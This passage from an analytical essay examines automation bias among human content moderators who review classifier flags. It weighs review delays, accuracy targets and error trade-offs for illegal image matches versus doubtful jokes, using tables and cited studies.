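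Other moderators chose whatever took the least effort. Removing a post took two steps and reducing its visibility took four, so one moderator skipped content flagged for reduced visibility, and it stayed up until someone else dealt with it. This supports the earlier predictions that extra steps discourage a decision, as in the emissions task, and that a post stays as it was when an approver skips its flag. With 16 interviews and no comparison group, the research shows that these things happen but not how often.

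Chatterjee and colleagues report that platforms expect at least 95% accuracy. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, also describes pressure to meet volume and accuracy requirements, with little tolerance for mistakes. Such a target does not by itself prevent careless approval. A moderator can meet it without reading the posts, by approving every flag if 2.4% of flags are false or by rejecting every flag if 95% are. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, explains that platforms often break errors down into wrong removals and missed violations. This breakdown would expose both strategies.

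A moderator's score also depends on whose answer is treated as correct. The TSPA says quality checks usually mean that another reviewer or an expert reviews the decision again. On contested posts, two people may agree less than 95% of the time however careful they are, so a moderator scores best by predicting what the checker will decide. If the checker also sees the classifier's flag, agreeing with the flag is a good prediction. The experiments on accountability didn't test whether having to answer for decisions makes people more deferential for this reason.

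### Late feedback and distressing material

In the life-support experiment, seeing one wrong diagnosis early on seems to have prevented most later errors. Moderators may rarely get such a clear lesson. If a platform rechecked 2% of decisions, a moderator handling 1,500 items a shift would hear back on 30 of them. Appeals are slower, with Appeals Centre Europe taking 65 days on average to decide a dispute. In that time, a moderator working five shifts a week would make about 70,000 more decisions. It's unclear whether the moderator would hear the result of the appeal.

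It is therefore unclear whether early failures by the system would help moderators. A platform could recreate the effect by showing moderators mistakes the system is known to have made and explaining them straight away, but only for posts where the right decision is not in dispute.

Moderators also have a reason to avoid looking at the evidence, which pilots and prescribers usually don't. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, cite research linking moderation to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025) describes gruelling targets with little psychological support, and UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* calls for time limits on exposure and an end to productivity targets for the worst material. Approving a flag at a glance would spare a moderator from studying an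 image or reading a violent post to the end. None of the automation bias experiments measured whether people do this.

*HateBuffer* had 80 participants moderate comments for a fictional news site, with some seeing softened versions that hid the target of the abuse or rephrased the insults. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group, but the softened versions did not measurably reduce fatigue or negative emotion. Moderators may also trust the automated rephrasing too much, and a poor paraphrase could turn a joke into an insult or the reverse. One group could check by clicking to see the original wording.

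### A known illegal image and a doubtful joke

These differences can have opposite effects in different cases. For example, software might match a new upload to a known image of child sexual abuse, when only one such match in 1,000 is wrong. In another case, a classifier might flag a joke about a nationality as hate speech, in a queue where 95% of flags are false.

While a case waits for review, approval leaves violations up and monitoring leaves harmless posts down. Let p be the chance that the flag is wrong, V the harm per hour of leaving a violation up, and R the harm per hour of a wrong removal. With equal delays, monitoring does less harm during the wait if:

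V / R > p / (1 − p)

For the image, the right-hand side is about 0.001, so removing it at once is better unless an hour of wrongful removal does about 1,000 times as much harm as an hour of leaving a violating image up. For the joke, it is 19, so the platform should remove it before review only if an hour of real hate speech does at least 19 times as much harm as an hour without a harmless joke. The delay matters in practice. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, notes that content typically waits for review because reviewers are scarce and the number of flags fluctuates.

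Review also adds little to the image matches. If 10 of 10,000 matches were wrong and an approver caught six of them, the approver would have to reject fewer than 0.06% of the correct matches to avoid adding more errors than they removed. They would also have to look at thousands of terrible images. Review helps more with flagged jokes, because 950 of every 1,000 would be harmless. Even a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of false flags, like Anthropic's testers, would save 129 of those jokes.

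The other findings mostly point the same way, with some important exceptions.

| Earlier finding | Known illegal image | Doubtful joke |
|---|---|---|
| People overlook rare errors | Favours monitoring, since approvers would almost never see a wrong match | Favours approval, though reviewers may reject the few real attacks |
| Reviewers miss danger that only the context reveals | Makes little difference if the image is illegal in any context | Favours approval, but only if the reviewer sees the conversation |
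| People find plausible mistakes hardest to reject | Makes little difference to an exact match | Weakens approval |
| One wrong entry in Meta's image bank caused hundreds of removals | Favours approval of each entry before it joins the bank | Makes little difference to a single post |
| Patriot crews confirmed attacks on wrong targets | Favours a careful separate check before any step that is hard to undo | Matters if the platform will also ban the user |

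The last row needs care because a platform can restore a post, whereas nobody can recall a missile. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. The military case for requiring approval is therefore much weaker when the only action is removal. But Feerst points out that the hard part of finding child abuse images is to avoid ruining people's lives over false matches. If a false match leads to a police investigation, restoring the photograph does not undo the investigation. The platform can remove the image automatically and still require a person to approve the report, though the Patriot crews show that approval under pressure may not protect anyone.

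Requiring one moderator's approval for the joke ensures only that a person decides, and a different moderator might have decided the other way. Koshy and colleagues built a tool that predicts which cases moderators will disagree about and recommends them for a vote. In a simulation on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set based on a real forum's rule, 60% of cases had to go to a panel to achieve this. In one version of the design, moderators could not see earlier votes until they had cast their own. This avoids one weakness of Skitka's pairs, who shared a screen and did no better than individuals. Nobody has tested whether separate votes reduce automation bias when every voter sees the same flag.

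### What transfers is the mechanism

The best reason to expect automation bias in moderation is that groups as different as students, pilots, radiologists and software testers have all accepted wrong outputs they could have checked. Moderation also has the conditions that seem to encourage this, often in a stronger form. The work is repetitive, time is short, and agreeing with the tool can take less effort than judging the content independently. Researchers have also observed moderators following a tool's cues mechanically.

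However, most of those experiments used tasks with a right answer and a system that people had reason to trust. If either condition is missing, the prediction can reverse. Moderators whose flags are mostly false have good reason to distrust them, and Reddit's moderators readily overruled their bots. Where the rule is in dispute, it may be impossible to say whether following the flag was an error.

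This objection is a stronger reason to avoid borrowing the numbers than to reject the mechanism. People would probably still check less when checking takes a lot of effort and rarely changes anything. The effect on errors depends on the queue. A hypothetical moderator with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 would be 77% accurate on an even mix of harmless and harmful posts, about as good as the participants in *HateBuffer*. This moderator considers both kinds of error equally bad and sets the best possible criterion for each queue.

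| Share of flags that are false | False flags caught | Correct flags wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 52% | 79% | 24% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 89% |

This moderator has no automation bias in any of the three queues, yet catches from 4% to nearly all of the false flags, depending on the queue. In the most accurate queue, the moderator has a lower catch rate than Anthropic's testers. In the least accurate one, the moderator would let through most of the real hate speech, which could be a serious failure if one violent threat matters more than many deleted jokes.

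A catch rate from another field is therefore of little use to a platform, even if the people are equally skilled. The rates from Zhang and colleagues' study of toxic posts and Sekwenz and colleagues' study of illegal posts are more relevant because the tasks are closer to moderation, but the participants were not professional moderators and saw far more misleading cases than some real queues contain. A platform can more safely assume that an effect will have the same direction than that it will have the same size, provided the platform first finds out how often its own flags are wrong.
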